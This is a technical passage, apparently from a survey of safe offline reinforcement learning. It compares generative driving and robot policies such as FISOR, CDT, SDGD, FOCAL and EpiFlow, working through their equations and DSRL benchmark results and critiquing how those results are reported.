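So drawing more samples almost completely corrects a moderate error but makes a larger one nearly certain. The ten unsafe actions posed the same problem, but here the search covers 16 samples from a model of the logs instead of every possible action. This restriction helps more when the model produces fewer outliers. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues, who take the sample with the highest estimated reward, found that drawing more samples made results worse with their simple network but not with the better one.

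The last column shows the loss in reward. Even when every hazard estimate is correct, the car almost always waits, because waiting has the lowest hazard and picking the lowest-hazard sample overrides the policy's preference for the large gap. The loss is smaller at FISOR's own setting of $\alpha_r = 3$, where each sample has a 91 per cent chance of proposing the large gap and all 16 propose it about 22 per cent of the time. The loss should also be smaller on an open road, where no violation is in reach and every action has a hazard near $-1$. Small errors in the critic mostly determine which action has the lowest estimate there, so most of the preference for reward can remain.

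FOCAL instead takes the action with the highest estimated reward among the samples with a hazard of zero or less. If no sample qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest hazard. With the same 16 samples, this rule would choose the large gap almost every time if the hazards were correct. But if the critic misjudged the small gap's hazard as $-0.1$, it would choose the small gap 99.9 per cent of the time. FISOR's rule gives up reward so that an error in the sign of one hazard is usually not enough to cause a crash. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* acknowledges that filtering reduces violations without eliminating them.

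### FISOR with parts removed

Zheng and colleagues tested two parts of the policy on six SafetyGymnasium tasks with a car robot. In one version they set the weight in infeasible states to zero, and in the other they replaced the diffusion model with a Gaussian. The table gives normalised cost.

| Task | FISOR | Gaussian policy | No objective in infeasible states |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 4.61 |
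| CarButton2 | 0.58 | 1.73 | 6.53 |
| CarPush1 | 0.28 | 1.21 | 0.86 |
| CarPush2 | 0.89 | 4.45 | 3.10 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.83 | 2.71 | 4.00 |
| CarGoal2 | 0.33 | 2.82 | 5.46 |

Each change pushed the cost over the limit on five of the six tasks. With a limit of 10, the CarButton2 scores correspond to a cost per episode of about 65 without the infeasible objective, 17 with a Gaussian policy and 6 for FISOR.

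The infeasible states probably matter so much because the program labels too many states infeasible. In some of them, such as those at the edge of the road, the car can still escape if the policy has learned how. Setting the weight to zero removes all training in the infeasible states, so the network has to extrapolate from other states. The test therefore shows that the policy needs training in the infeasible states, but not that minimising hazard works better there than, for instance, simply imitating the drivers.

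The Gaussian results are consistent with the argument about averaged manoeuvres, and Zheng and colleagues attribute them to a poor fit to the data both inside and outside the feasible region. But the ablation reports only cost, so we can't tell whether the Gaussian policy earned more reward in exchange. It also doesn't report variation between runs.

An imitation experiment on three MetaDrive tasks tested the hazard weights on high-reward drives, some safe and some not, with the rewards deleted. In feasible states, actions with a hazard of zero or less got a weight of 1 and the rest got 0. The policy reportedly imitated the expert driving while avoiding unsafe outcomes, and did better than plain imitation and two versions of it with a cost penalty.

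### Varying the expectile and the number of samples

FISOR has no cost limit to tune, but it has an expectile $\tau$, two temperatures and a number of samples, and Zheng and colleagues list this tuning as a limitation. They varied the expectile and the number of samples on CarPush1. A larger $\tau$ or fewer samples made the policy more aggressive, and the opposite changes made it more cautious, as the calculations above would suggest. Neither setting had much effect on whether the policy met the limit. They used $\tau = 0.9$ and 16 samples for all 26 benchmark tasks, which is some evidence that the method does not need separate tuning for each task.

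This test is easy to pass on CarPush1, though. FISOR's normalised cost there is 0.28, so it could more than triple before the policy counted as unsafe. CarPush1 is also the only one of the six car tasks on which FISOR stayed within the limit without its objective for infeasible states. A sweep on CarPush2 or CarGoal1, where the costs are 0.89 and 0.83, would be a much stricter check.

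## What do other generative policies change?

FISOR generates one action at a time, doesn't let the user set a cost limit, and needs several passes through a network for each action. Other designs change one or more of these choices. Some generate a whole stretch of driving, or let the user choose the cost limit after training. Others replace the diffusion model with a faster kind of model, and a few also change how they combine reward and safety.

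### Requesting a return and a cost

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) treats driving as a sequence to continue, as a language model does with text. In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) label each step of every recorded drive with the total reward still to come in that drive, $R_t$, and the total cost still to come, $C_t$. They then train a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to predict what the driver did next from the last few steps and their labels. Training is therefore a form of imitation, with no critic and no multiplier.

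Once the car is on the road, the user supplies the first pair of labels. *CORMA* (2026) describes how the program then updates them, by subtracting what the car has earned and incurred:

$$R_{t+1} = R_t - r_t, \qquad C_{t+1} = C_t - c_t.$$

If the cost budget is 10 and the first step costs 2, the next label is 8. A stricter limit only changes a number in the input, so the model doesn't need retraining. Liu and colleagues report that CDT adapted to new limits this way, while the earlier methods they tested failed to.

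The user can request a return and a cost that never occurred together in the data. Suppose that recorded drives with a cost of 10 or less earned at most 300, and that drives earning 400 had a cost of about 40. If the user requests a return of 400 at a cost of 10, no recorded drive matches both targets. Plain imitation doesn't determine which target to prioritize, so the car may well drive like the people who earned 400. Liu and colleagues found that adding a cost target to an ordinary Decision Transformer hardly ensures safety. To handle conflicting requests, they take the best recorded drive within the cost budget, relabel it with the impossible request, and add it to the training set, so that the network learns to meet the cost target and accept a lower return.

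To describe how much reward and safety conflict in a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, they compare the best return at or below the limit with the best return at or above it:

$$\epsilon = \max_{\tau\in\mathcal{D}:\,C(\tau)\le l} R(\tau) \;-\; \max_{\tau\in\mathcal{D}:\,C(\tau)\ge l} R(\tau).$$

If the highest reward among drives with a cost of at least 10 is 450, then $\epsilon = 300 - 450 = -150$, and a policy that maximizes reward alone will probably break the limit. If $\epsilon$ is large and positive, the most rewarding drives are already safe, and standard offline methods that ignored cost did well on such datasets. Liu and colleagues conjecture that, among datasets for the same task, the problem gets harder as $\epsilon$ falls.

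Requests can also fall outside the range of the data during a drive. If the car has incurred a cost of 12 against a budget of 10, the label becomes $-2$, but no recorded drive has a negative remaining cost. Data for zero-cost requests is also scarce. In three of the DSRL velocity datasets, fewer than 3 per cent of the trajectories have zero cost.

Labels based on outcomes also mix skill with luck. Suppose half the drivers at a junction wait and get a return of 1, while the other half pull out into a small gap and get a return of 2, with a 10 per cent chance of a collision. In every recorded drive with a return of 2 and a cost of zero, the driver pulled out and avoided a collision. A car asked for that return and cost would always pull out, and it would collide one time in ten. Liu and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that a policy can reliably reproduce any recorded trajectory.

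### Generating a stretch of the drive

A diffusion planner trains on segments of recorded trajectories instead of single actions. To plan the next stretch of the drive, it removes noise from all the steps of a segment together. The car carries out the first few steps, and then the planner makes a new plan.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints* (2023) introduced TREBI, which plans in this way under a cost budget that can change in real time. TREBI uses *classifier guidance*, in which a separate network predicts a quantity such as the plan's total cost, and the gradient of that prediction steers the denoising. The network therefore has to rate plans that are still mostly noise, a difficulty FISOR avoids by weighting its training loss. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*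 that the correlation between predicted and true cost was low and unstable on several DSRL tasks.

Their own planner, SDGD, aims to sample trajectories from

$$p^*(\tau \mid l) \propto p_\beta(\tau)\;\mathbb{I}[C(\tau)\le l]\;\exp(\rho R(\tau)),$$

where $p_\beta$ is the distribution of recorded trajectories and $\rho$ sets how strongly the planner prefers reward. The reward term varies smoothly, so its gradient is useful. The limit is a cut-off that gives no direction to follow, because a plan costing 30 and a plan costing 11 are both simply over a limit of 10. Chen and colleagues therefore use a gradient only for reward and make the cost limit an input to the denoising network.

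They strengthen the effect of the limit with *classifier-free guidance*. The network learns to denoise both with the limit as an input and without it. If $u_\theta(\cdot, l)$ and $u_\theta(\cdot, \varnothing)$ are the two directions in which it would change a noisy plan $\tau_k$, SDGD moves the plan along

$$(1+w)\,u_\theta(\tau_k, l) - w\,u_\theta(\tau_k, \varnothing) + \rho\,\nabla R_\phi(\tau_k),$$

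where $R_\phi$ is a learned prediction of the return. Suppose that, for the speed at one planned step, the network's direction is $+0.4$ without the limit and $+0.1$ with it. With $w = 1$, the first two terms give $2 \times 0.1 - 0.4 = -0.2$, so the plan slows down even though both versions of the network would speed it up. With $w = 8$ they give $-2.3$. Guidance exaggerates the effect of the limit, so the result is no longer an exact sample from $p^*$.

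The reward gradient can undo some of this caution, because the recorded drives with high returns often had high costs too. Chen and colleagues reduce the problem by relabelling the returns used to train $R_\phi$. They subtract a penalty from the return of any segment that incurs a cost in its first few steps, which the car would carry out before planning again. The penalty is large enough to rank every such segment below every segment without an early cost. If the reward per step lies between 0 and 1, a plan has 32 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty must exceed 27.5.

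They also derive an approximate bound on the extra cost that reward guidance causes. Relabelling lowers it if moving away from early violations also tends to lower total cost along the denoising path and the approximation error is small. The result compares two versions of the planner and does not limit the cost of either.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the limit and the reward need different mechanisms by swapping the mechanisms. They guided the planner with a cost gradient and made reward the input. The table gives normalised cost.

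| Task | SDGD | Roles swapped |
|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 0.63 | 2.01 |
| CarButton2 | 0.62 | 1.11 |
| HopperVelocity | 0.34 | 1.92 |
| CarRun | 0.03 | 3.84 |
| DroneRun | 0.58 | 9.38 |

The swapped version exceeded the limit on all five tasks, which is fairly strong evidence that cost gradients are the weak point. In another test, one trained model kept its cost below the current limit as the limit rose from 1 to 3 to 10 within an episode.

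SDGD still needs well-chosen values of $w$ and $\rho$ to keep cost within the requested limit. On MetaDrive, with the strongest reward guidance tested, raising $w$ from 1 to 8 lowered normalised cost from 1.84 to 0.21 and reward from 0.51 to 0.31. The requested limit was the same in both cases, so a user can't rely on that number alone to control cost.

Planning is also slow. On a workstation graphics card, SDGD makes 2.1 decisions per second and TREBI makes 1.1. A car at 120 km/h would travel about 16 metres between SDGD's decisions and 30 metres between TREBI's. The TREBI paper suggests starting each plan from the previous one, or planning less often.

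Chen and colleagues argue that planning a whole segment at once avoids the errors that build up when a model predicts each step from the one before, and they show that these errors grow with the length of the prediction. The argument applies less directly to CDT, which predicts only actions and reads the real state at every step, although its mistakes can still lead the car into unfamiliar states.

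A policy can adapt to different cost limits without a generative model. In *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (CAPS), Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024) train one policy for high reward, another for low cost and optionally some in between. In each state, CAPS adds the cost so far to the estimated future cost of each policy's action, discards actions whose total exceeds the limit, and takes the remaining action with the highest estimated reward. If none remains, it takes the action with the lowest estimated cost. Two policies were enough for competitive results. CAPS compares only a few actions, so it is less likely to choose one whose cost is badly underestimated, but it still needs the cost critic's estimates to be accurate in absolute terms. Chemingui and colleagues say that TREBI relies on a fixed limit during training, but this is hard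 to reconcile with TREBI's stated purpose and with Chen and colleagues' tests of TREBI under changing limits.

### Decoding an action in one pass

A conditional variational autoencoder generates an action much faster than a diffusion model. During training, an encoder turns a recorded state and action into a short list of numbers $z$, called a latent, and a decoder reconstructs the action from $s$ and $z$. Training also keeps the latents close to a standard normal distribution. To act, the program draws $z$ from that distribution and decodes it in one pass.

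*Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced LSPC, which uses the latents to restrict the policy. It first trains an autoencoder to reconstruct mainly safe actions, so that likely latents decode to cautious driving. It then searches that latent space for actions with high reward. In the junction example, waiting and pulling out into a large gap would both have likely latents, and the program would choose between them by reward. Because the decoder produces actions like those in the data, LSPC needs no separate divergence limit. But which actions count as safe depends on learned cost estimates, so an unsafe action can also get a likely latent if its cost is underestimated.

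FOCAL, from *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, also decodes actions but trains the decoder with the critics' gradients. It uses the same hazard estimate as FISOR. For a recorded action $a$ and its reconstruction $\hat a$, it minimises

$$\|a-\hat a\|^2 - \lambda_r Q_r(s,\hat a) \quad \text{if } V_h(s)\le 0 \text{ and } Q_h(s,a)\le 0,$$

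$$\|a-\hat a\|^2 + \lambda_h Q_h(s,\hat a) \quad \text{if } V_h(s)> 0 \text{ and } Q_h(s,a)> 0,$$

together with the usual penalty on the latents. Each recorded step therefore uses the gradient of only one critic, so FOCAL needs no weight to trade reward against hazard within a step. The gradients of different steps still add up, because all the steps share one network.

In a feasible state, the first loss is smallest at $\hat a = a + \tfrac{\lambda_r}{2}\nabla Q_r(s,\hat a)$, a short move from the recorded action towards higher reward. If $\lambda_r = 0.05$ and the estimated reward rises by 4 per unit of steering, the move is 0.1. The loss has no hazard term for these states. If the hazard rises by 10 per unit of steering in the same direction, a recorded action with a hazard of $-0.5$ yields a training target with a hazard of $+0.5$. FOCAL has a proven bound on this increase, but the bound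 covers only the training targets, not the actions the car finally takes.

FOCAL drops the steps that fit neither case. Some are hazardous actions in feasible states, which FISOR also excludes. The others are safe actions in states classed as infeasible, which FOCAL treats as a contradiction between the critics. Dropping this second kind can discard useful data. In the three-state example, FISOR wrongly classed the edge of the road as infeasible because few drivers braked there. FOCAL uses the same expectile, discount and crash value, so it would discard the braking steps and train only on the drivers who continued, whereas FISOR gives the braking steps the largest weight it allows. On AntVelocity, fewer than 5 per cent of steps were contradictory, and keeping them made little difference. That task may contain few states where the only safe action is rare in the data.

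### How critic errors reach the policy

Errors in the critics make FISOR's exponential weights too large on average, and FOCAL's developers show that they also make the weights vary widely. For an action with a true advantage of zero and a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the variance of the weight is

$$e^{\alpha^2\sigma^2}\left(e^{\alpha^2\sigma^2}-1\right).$$

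With FISOR's $\alpha_r = 3$, this is about 80 when $\sigma = 0.5$ and 66 million when $\sigma = 1$. The variance of FOCAL's update is at most a constant times the variance of the critic's error, so doubling $\sigma$ quadruples the bound.

The contrast is smaller in practice because the exponential result applies to uncapped weights, while FISOR caps them at 100 in feasible states. Weights between 0 and 100 can't have a variance above 2,500. The constant in FOCAL's bound may also be large, because it includes how sensitive the actor's output is to its parameters, and the developers leave part of that term unbounded. So the theorem shows that FOCAL's variance grows more slowly, but that variance may not always be smaller.

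FOCAL also carries a risk that weighting avoids, because it uses the critics' slopes at reconstructed actions, which may lie slightly outside the data. FISOR's weights use the critics' values only at recorded actions. FOCAL's reconstruction term keeps the reconstructed actions close to the recorded ones but doesn't ensure that the slopes there are right.

### Narrower sampling near danger

When the car is running, FOCAL draws latents with a standard deviation that depends on the estimated hazard:

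$$\sigma_z(s) = \min\{1,\ \max\{0.1,\ -V_h(s)\}\}.$$

On an open road, where $V_h = -1$, the scale is 1. It falls to 0.4 at $V_h = -0.4$ and is 0.1 at or beyond the boundary of the feasible region. Latents close to zero decode to the most typical actions, so the car experiments less where mistakes are more serious. FOCAL then filters 16 decoded actions with its critics.

This rule's developers compared it with fixed scales on four tasks. Two had zero cost at every setting, and the table gives normalised cost on the other two.

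| Task | Scale 1.0 | Scale 0.5 | Scale 0.1 | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1.63 | 1.36 | 1.43 | 0.80 |
| DroneRun | 0.80 | 1.26 | 1.33 | 0.58 |

Only the adaptive scale met the limit on CarGoal1. Always sampling narrowly was not safer, perhaps because the filter then has to choose among 16 nearly identical actions. The fixed scales of 1.0 and 0.5 gave almost the same return on every task because FOCAL also clips every latent number to between $-0.5$ and 0.5. After clipping, their standard deviations are similar, at about 0.43 and 0.36 respectively.

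The number of samples mattered less for safety. On five other tasks, FOCAL met the limit even with one sample, when it had no other actions to choose from. On Hopper, increasing the number of samples from one to 16 raised reward from 0.50 to 0.83 and lowered cost from 0.40 to zero.

The developers also checked the hazard critic against later outcomes. Among steps that were followed later in the episode by a violation, the critic had approved the action in 12.5 per cent on CarCircle, 22.1 per cent on AntCircle and 25.7 per cent on DroneRun. Some of those actions may have been safe and the mistake made later, so the figures combine errors by the critic and the policy. They are still far too high for a hard constraint, and the developers claim no guarantee for individual states.

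FOCAL's clearest advantage over FISOR is speed. It completed 1,000 steps of the Walker2d velocity task in 1.43 seconds, including the simulator's own time, while FISOR took about 18 seconds. A car at 120 km/h would travel about 5 centimetres during one FOCAL step and 60 centimetres during one FISOR step. FISOR's delay might be tolerable on similar hardware, but a car's onboard computer would probably be slower than the data-centre card used in the test.

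### Flow matching

*Flow matching* is a simpler relative of diffusion. *Flow Q-Learning* (2025) explains it as learning a velocity field that carries noise to data. The program draws Gaussian noise $z$, a recorded action $a$ and a time $t$ between 0 and 1, mixes the noise and the action, and trains a network to predict the direction from one to the other:

$$a_t = (1-t)z + ta, \qquad \min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\|v_\theta(a_t,s,t)-(a-z)\|^2\big].$$

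To choose an action, the policy draws new noise and follows the predicted velocity from $t=0$ to $t=1$ in several small steps. It adds no noise during these steps, so each initial draw leads to one fixed action, as Li, Kim and Herbert explain in *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026).

With too few steps, the program can choose actions that no driver took. In the example of the ladder in the middle of the road, half the drivers steer to $-1$ and half to $+1$. At $t=0$ the noise contains no information about which way the driver went, so the best prediction points to the average action, 0. If the program covers the whole distance in one step, it always drives into the ladder. With two steps and a perfectly trained network, about 42 per cent of actions still fall between $-0.5$ and 0.5. With ten steps, about one in 10,000 do.

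Flow Q-Learning gets an action in one pass by training a second network. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lays out the algorithm. The multi-step flow model $\mu_\theta$ imitates the data, and a one-step actor $\mu_\omega$ minimises

$$-Q(s,\mu_\omega(s,z)) + \alpha\|\mu_\omega(s,z)-\mu_\theta(s,z)\|^2.$$

The flow model and the one-step actor start from the same noise. If the flow model turns $z = 0.3$ into a steer to the right, the actor is trained to steer right for that $z$ too, not to average left and right. The critic's gradient passes only through the actor, which according to *Flow Q-Learning* avoids the instability of sending gradients back through every step of the flow. The algorithm has no safety constraint.

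### One value for reward and safety

FISOR's reward critic includes reward that the car could earn only by driving dangerously later. Tayal, Tayal and Prakash (2026), in *EpiFlow*, try to remove this flaw by estimating reward and safety together. They ask whether the car can earn at least some return $g$ without ever breaking the rule, and define

$$\hat V(s,g) = \max_\pi \min\Big\{\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t - g,\ \ \min_t \gamma^t \ell(s_t)\Big\},$$

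where $\ell$ is a safety margin that is negative when a state breaks the rule. The first term is the surplus over the requested return and the second is the worst margin. $\hat V(s,g)$ is at least zero when one policy achieves both aims, and the best safe return from $s$ is the largest $g$ for which this holds. This is an *epigraph* formulation, a standard way of turning a constrained maximisation into a search for an achievable threshold.

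Suppose the car can stay in its lane for a return of 50 and a margin of 3. If it pulls up behind the slow lorry instead, it can wait there safely for a return of 30 and a margin of 3, or overtake on the blind bend for a return of 80 and a margin of $-2$. A reward-only critic gives pulling up a value of 80 and so ranks it above staying in lane. With $g=50$, ignoring the discount on the margin, staying in lane scores $\min\{0,3\}=0$, waiting scores $\min\{-20,3\}=-20$ and overtaking scores $\min\{30,-2\}=-2$, so staying in lane correctly ranks first.

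In a deterministic environment, these values satisfy

$$\hat V(s,g) = \min\big\{\ell(s),\ \gamma\max_a \hat V(s',g')\big\}, \qquad g' = \frac{g-r}{\gamma}.$$

As the car earns reward, the return it still needs changes accordingly. The update creates a problem offline, because $g$ appears only as an input to the next estimate. A network can fit the equation almost perfectly by ignoring $g$ and learning safety alone. Tayal and colleagues prevent this by penalising estimates above the bound

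$$\hat V(s,g) \le \min\{V_r(s)-g,\ V_s(s)\},$$

where $V_r$ is the best return without regard to safety and $V_s$ is the best achievable margin.

The bound makes the estimate depend on $g$, but it is loose where reward and safety conflict. Behind the lorry, $V_r$ is 80 and $V_s$ is 3, so with $g=50$ the bound allows a value of 3, while the true value is $-2$. The recursion has to lower the estimate from 3 to $-2$, but its result can stop depending on $g$.

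EpiFlow finds the largest achievable $g$ in each state by repeatedly halving an interval, then trains a one-step actor as in Flow Q-Learning, with $\hat Q(s,g,a)$ in place of the reward critic. An earlier version of the work, *Epigraph-Guided Flow Matching for Safe and Performant Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead reweighted the recorded actions before fitting the flow, which is closer to FISOR's method.

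Overestimating the achievable return is dangerous because it can make the policy prefer a collision to a large shortfall in return. If the program wrongly sets $g$ to 80 in the lorry example, staying in lane scores $-30$, while overtaking still scores $-2$. Searching for the largest $g$ that passes the test also favours states where the estimate is too high. If no $g$ passes, the program uses the lowest value in its range, which directs the policy towards safety.

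Tayal and colleagues tested EpiFlow on boat navigation, SafetyGymnasium and BulletSafetyGym, with 500 episodes and five training runs. They report competitive returns and near-zero violations. The formulation imposes a hard constraint, but the trained policy enforces it only as well as the networks approximate $\hat V$. The theory also assumes deterministic dynamics.

*Safe Flow Q-Learning* (Tayal, Tayal and Prakash, 2026) combines Flow Q-Learning with a separate safety value, which is based on reachability like FISOR's. Its one-step actor selects safe, rewarding actions directly, without generating a batch of candidates and rejecting some. The method also adjusts its safety threshold on held-out data to allow for errors in the learned boundary. In this general kind of calibration, a program might rank 99 unsafe examples by how safe they appear and set the threshold so that only the top four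 pass. A new unsafe example from the same source would then pass at most 5 per cent of the time.

That guarantee is probabilistic and requires the new cases to be *exchangeable* with the calibration data, meaning that shuffling all the cases together would not change the probabilities. A trained policy that drives differently from the recorded drivers will encounter a different mix of states, so this condition may fail when the guarantee matters most. The method's tests covered boat navigation and Safety Gymnasium tasks.

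### A diffusion model used only for training

DRCORL still uses a diffusion model in training but doesn't run it in the car. In *Don't Trade Off Safety*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) first train the diffusion model to imitate the drivers. They then train a simple, fast policy, using the diffusion model as a guide to what the drivers would do.

A simple policy that can't represent both ways around the ladder can still avoid it by always choosing the same one. If half the drivers steered right, a policy that always steers right has a divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$ of only $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, while one that steers at the ladder has a far larger divergence because no driver did that. Penalizing the reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\pi)$, would push the policy to cover both manoeuvres and bring back the averaging problem.

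Guo and colleagues also change the gradients when reward and cost conflict, which is commonly done by projection. Suppose the reward gradient for two policy parameters is $(3,1)$ and the direction that lowers cost is $(-1,1)$. Their inner product is $-2$, so a step along the reward gradient would raise cost. Removing the conflicting component from the reward gradient gives $(2,2)$, which still raises reward and, to first order, leaves cost unchanged. FOCAL avoids such conflicts within a single step, but they can still arise between steps. Both methods use gradients from learned critics, so a direction that appears harmless may still raise the true cost.

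*Don't Trade Off Safety* reports that DRCORL consistently met its cost limits with one set of hyperparameters and ran quickly. The paper's stated limitations are that a diffusion model and a critic must be trained beforehand and that reaching zero violations is still difficult.

The table sets these designs beside FISOR. CAPS is missing because it switches between ordinary policies.

| Method | What it generates | How safety enters | Can the limit change after training? | Computation when running |
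|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | One action, by diffusion | Hazard weights in training, then the safest of 16 samples | No limit to set | Five denoising steps; about 18 s per 1,000 steps |
| CDT | Next action in a sequence | Requested cost as an input | Yes | One transformer pass per action |
| TREBI | Trajectory segment, by diffusion | Guidance towards plans within the budget | Yes | Many denoising steps; 1.1 decisions per second |
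| SDGD | Trajectory segment, by diffusion | Cost limit as an input, relabelled returns | Yes | Many denoising steps; 2.1 decisions per second |
| LSPC | One action, by autoencoder | Latents that favour safe actions | No | One decoder pass |
| FOCAL | One action, by autoencoder | Hazard gradient in infeasible states, narrower sampling, filter | No limit to set | One decoder pass for 16 candidates; 1.43 s per 1,000 steps |
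| EpiFlow | One action, by one-step actor | Joint value for return and safety | No limit to set | One pass |
| Safe Flow Q-Learning | One action, by one-step actor | Reachability value with a calibrated threshold | No limit to set | One pass |
| DRCORL | One action, by simple policy | Cost limit and adjusted gradients in training | No | One pass through a small network |

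## How safe are these policies in tests, and what do the scores leave out?

The evidence that these designs are safe comes mainly from DSRL scores. In their main comparison, Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR against six other methods on 26 tasks. They trained each method on each task with three random seeds and ran 20 episodes per seed, so each score averages 60 episodes. The cost limit was 10 for SafetyGymnasium and 5 for the other two suites. The table shows the average normalised reward and cost for each suite, and the last column gives the number of tasks on which a method's average cost stayed within the limit.

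| Method | SafetyGymnasium reward | Cost | BulletSafetyGym reward | Cost | MetaDrive reward | Cost | Tasks within limit (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.35 | 6.05 | 0.72 | 10.58 | 0.40 | 3.21 | 0 |
| CDT | 0.50 | 4.31 | 0.63 | 2.09 | 0.25 | 1.45 | 8 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.38 | 11.38 | 0.71 | 10.63 | 0.59 | 7.48 | 0 |
| CPQ | 0.02 | 10.58 | 0.32 | 5.28 | −0.06 | 0.24 | 13 |
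| COptiDICE | 0.29 | 5.94 | 0.55 | 7.64 | 0.63 | 10.26 | 2 |
| TREBI | 0.28 | 1.36 | 0.56 | 2.45 | 0.13 | 3.18 | 5 |
| FISOR | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 26 |

FISOR is the only method that stays within the cost limit on every task, and its average cost is far lower than the other methods' on the first two suites. On MetaDrive, CPQ matches FISOR's cost but gets almost no reward.

The 26 tasks leave out 12 of DSRL's 38, including every task with the point robot and the velocity tasks for Hopper and Walker2d. Chen and colleagues tested their planner, SDGD, on all 38, and it met the limit on 36. They describe this as the strongest safety compliance in their comparison, so a perfect record may be harder to achieve on the full benchmark. On 21 tasks, SDGD also had the highest reward among the methods that met the limit.

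### A newer table with some of the same numbers

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* also compares methods on 26 tasks with the same limits, but replaces the two CarPush tasks with Hopper and Walker2d. It adds FOCAL and LSPC to the methods compared.

| Method | SafetyGymnasium reward | Cost | BulletSafetyGym reward | Cost | MetaDrive reward | Cost | Tasks within limit (of 26) |
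|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 0.49 | 1.29 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 1.22 | 15 |
| FISOR | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 26 |
| FOCAL | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 26 |

FOCAL gets clearly higher reward than FISOR on the robot tasks at a similar safety cost. On the driving tasks, FISOR is the better choice because FOCAL gets about the same reward at nearly three times the safety cost.

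This table is not an independent check of the first one. The two share six methods and 24 tasks, which gives 288 averages, and all 288 agree to the second decimal. CPQ's cost on CarButton1, for example, is 40.06 in both tables. The newer table gives it a standard deviation of 5.71 across three training runs, and with that much variation, two independent averages would agree this closely about once in a thousand attempts. FOCAL's developers say they used the official FISOR code and a standard library for most of the other methods, but the averages were very probably carried over from Zheng and colleagues. The standard deviations must come from elsewhere, since Zheng and colleagues printed none, and they are not fully consistent. FISOR's reward on DroneCircle is 0.48 in two of the newer paper's tables, with a deviation of 0.04 in one and 0.12 in the other.

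Where other groups' figures for FISOR differ from the original ones, they are less favourable. The largest discrepancy is on AntRun, where Tao and colleagues report a cost of 2.31, against the original 0.03. If Wang and Zhang divided costs by their stated limit of 10, their averages for FISOR are about 1.7 units of cost per episode on BulletSafetyGym and 3.8 on MetaDrive, roughly three times the 0.5 and 1.25 in Zheng and colleagues' table. FISOR still passes on both suites, but by a smaller margin. The groups that reported these higher costs were all comparing FISOR with their own methods.

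Tayal and colleagues included FISOR in their larger test of EpiFlow. Every method started from the same 500 randomly chosen safe states in each environment. They report that EpiFlow had the highest return among the methods with no observed violations on all eight BulletSafetyGym tasks. It had small safety violations on Hopper, CarButton1 and CarPush1, which they attribute to sparse data near the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

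Their table uses a cost limit of 10 throughout, whereas Zheng and colleagues use 5 for BulletSafetyGym. A policy with an average cost of 8 on a BulletSafetyGym task would therefore pass under their limit but fail under Zheng and colleagues' limit.

### Passing without doing anything useful

A policy can stay within the safety limit by achieving very little. CPQ stayed within the limit on 13 of Zheng and colleagues' 26 tasks, but its reward on those 13 never exceeded 0.08, on a scale where zero is the worst recorded return.

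On all nine MetaDrive tasks, CPQ's reward was slightly negative and its cost was between about 0.9 and 1.5 per episode. The cost shows that the car moved, and perhaps it left the road or hit something almost immediately. If so, the benchmark classes a car as safe even though it has an accident on most trips, because the cost of one accident is below the limit of 5.

The reachability method that Zheng and colleagues adapted from online learning also passed 13 tasks, with no reward above 0.02. On AntVelocity, it and CPQ have identical scores, a reward of −1.01 and a cost of 0.00. The ant robot is supposed to walk quickly without exceeding a speed limit, so one that falls over at the start would also have a cost of zero.

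FISOR has a few results like this too, with rewards of −0.02 on CarButton1, 0.01 on CarButton2 and −0.04 on SwimmerVelocity. A higher reward seems possible on SwimmerVelocity, where LSPC averaged 0.62 within the limit, although its cost varied widely between training runs. On the two CarButton tasks, no method in either table met the limit with a reward above 0.01. We can't tell from the scores whether the logs lack the information needed to learn a policy that is both safe and useful, or whether these methods are unable to find one.

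These cases also affect how to read Zheng and colleagues' claim that FISOR achieves the highest return in most tasks. They rank only the methods that stay within the limit, and by that rule FISOR leads on 20 of the 26 tasks. On seven of those 20, no other method met the limit, and on ten more, the best one that did had a reward of 0.08 or less. On the other nine of the 26 tasks, at least one other method met the limit with a reward above 0.08, and FISOR had the highest reward on three of them. Its advantage is therefore mostly in safety, and the evidence that it achieves higher reward than other safe policies is weak.

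### An average below the limit

Zheng and colleagues' abstract describes FISOR as "the only method that can guarantee safety satisfaction in all tasks". Their experiments show only that the average cost was within the limit in the episodes they ran, which can't establish a guarantee. A policy can also stay within that limit and still violate the hard constraint, as FISOR did on CarPush2, where its cost averaged 8.9 per episode. Its normalised cost was above zero on 19 of the 26 tasks, so it broke the hard constraint at least once on each of those.

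A cost printed as 0.00 may still include violations. On SafetyGymnasium, a normalised cost below 0.005 means less than 0.05 units per episode, or less than 3 units over 60 episodes. If each step in violation costs 1, there could have been two such steps. On the other suites, where the limit is 5, there could have been one.

The averages also don't show whether violations were frequent and mild or rare and severe. Reporting the share of episodes with any violation, and the worst episode, would show this without extra tests.

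FOCAL's developers state that their scores measure safety under this average-cost rule and not whether each state satisfies the constraint. Their separate check of the hazard critic does, however, let us estimate how often violations occurred. On CarCircle, the critic approved the action in 12.5 per cent of unsafe steps (those with a violation then or later in the episode) and 78.1 per cent of safe ones, and 3 per cent of the approved steps were unsafe. If $u$ is the share of all steps that were unsafe, then

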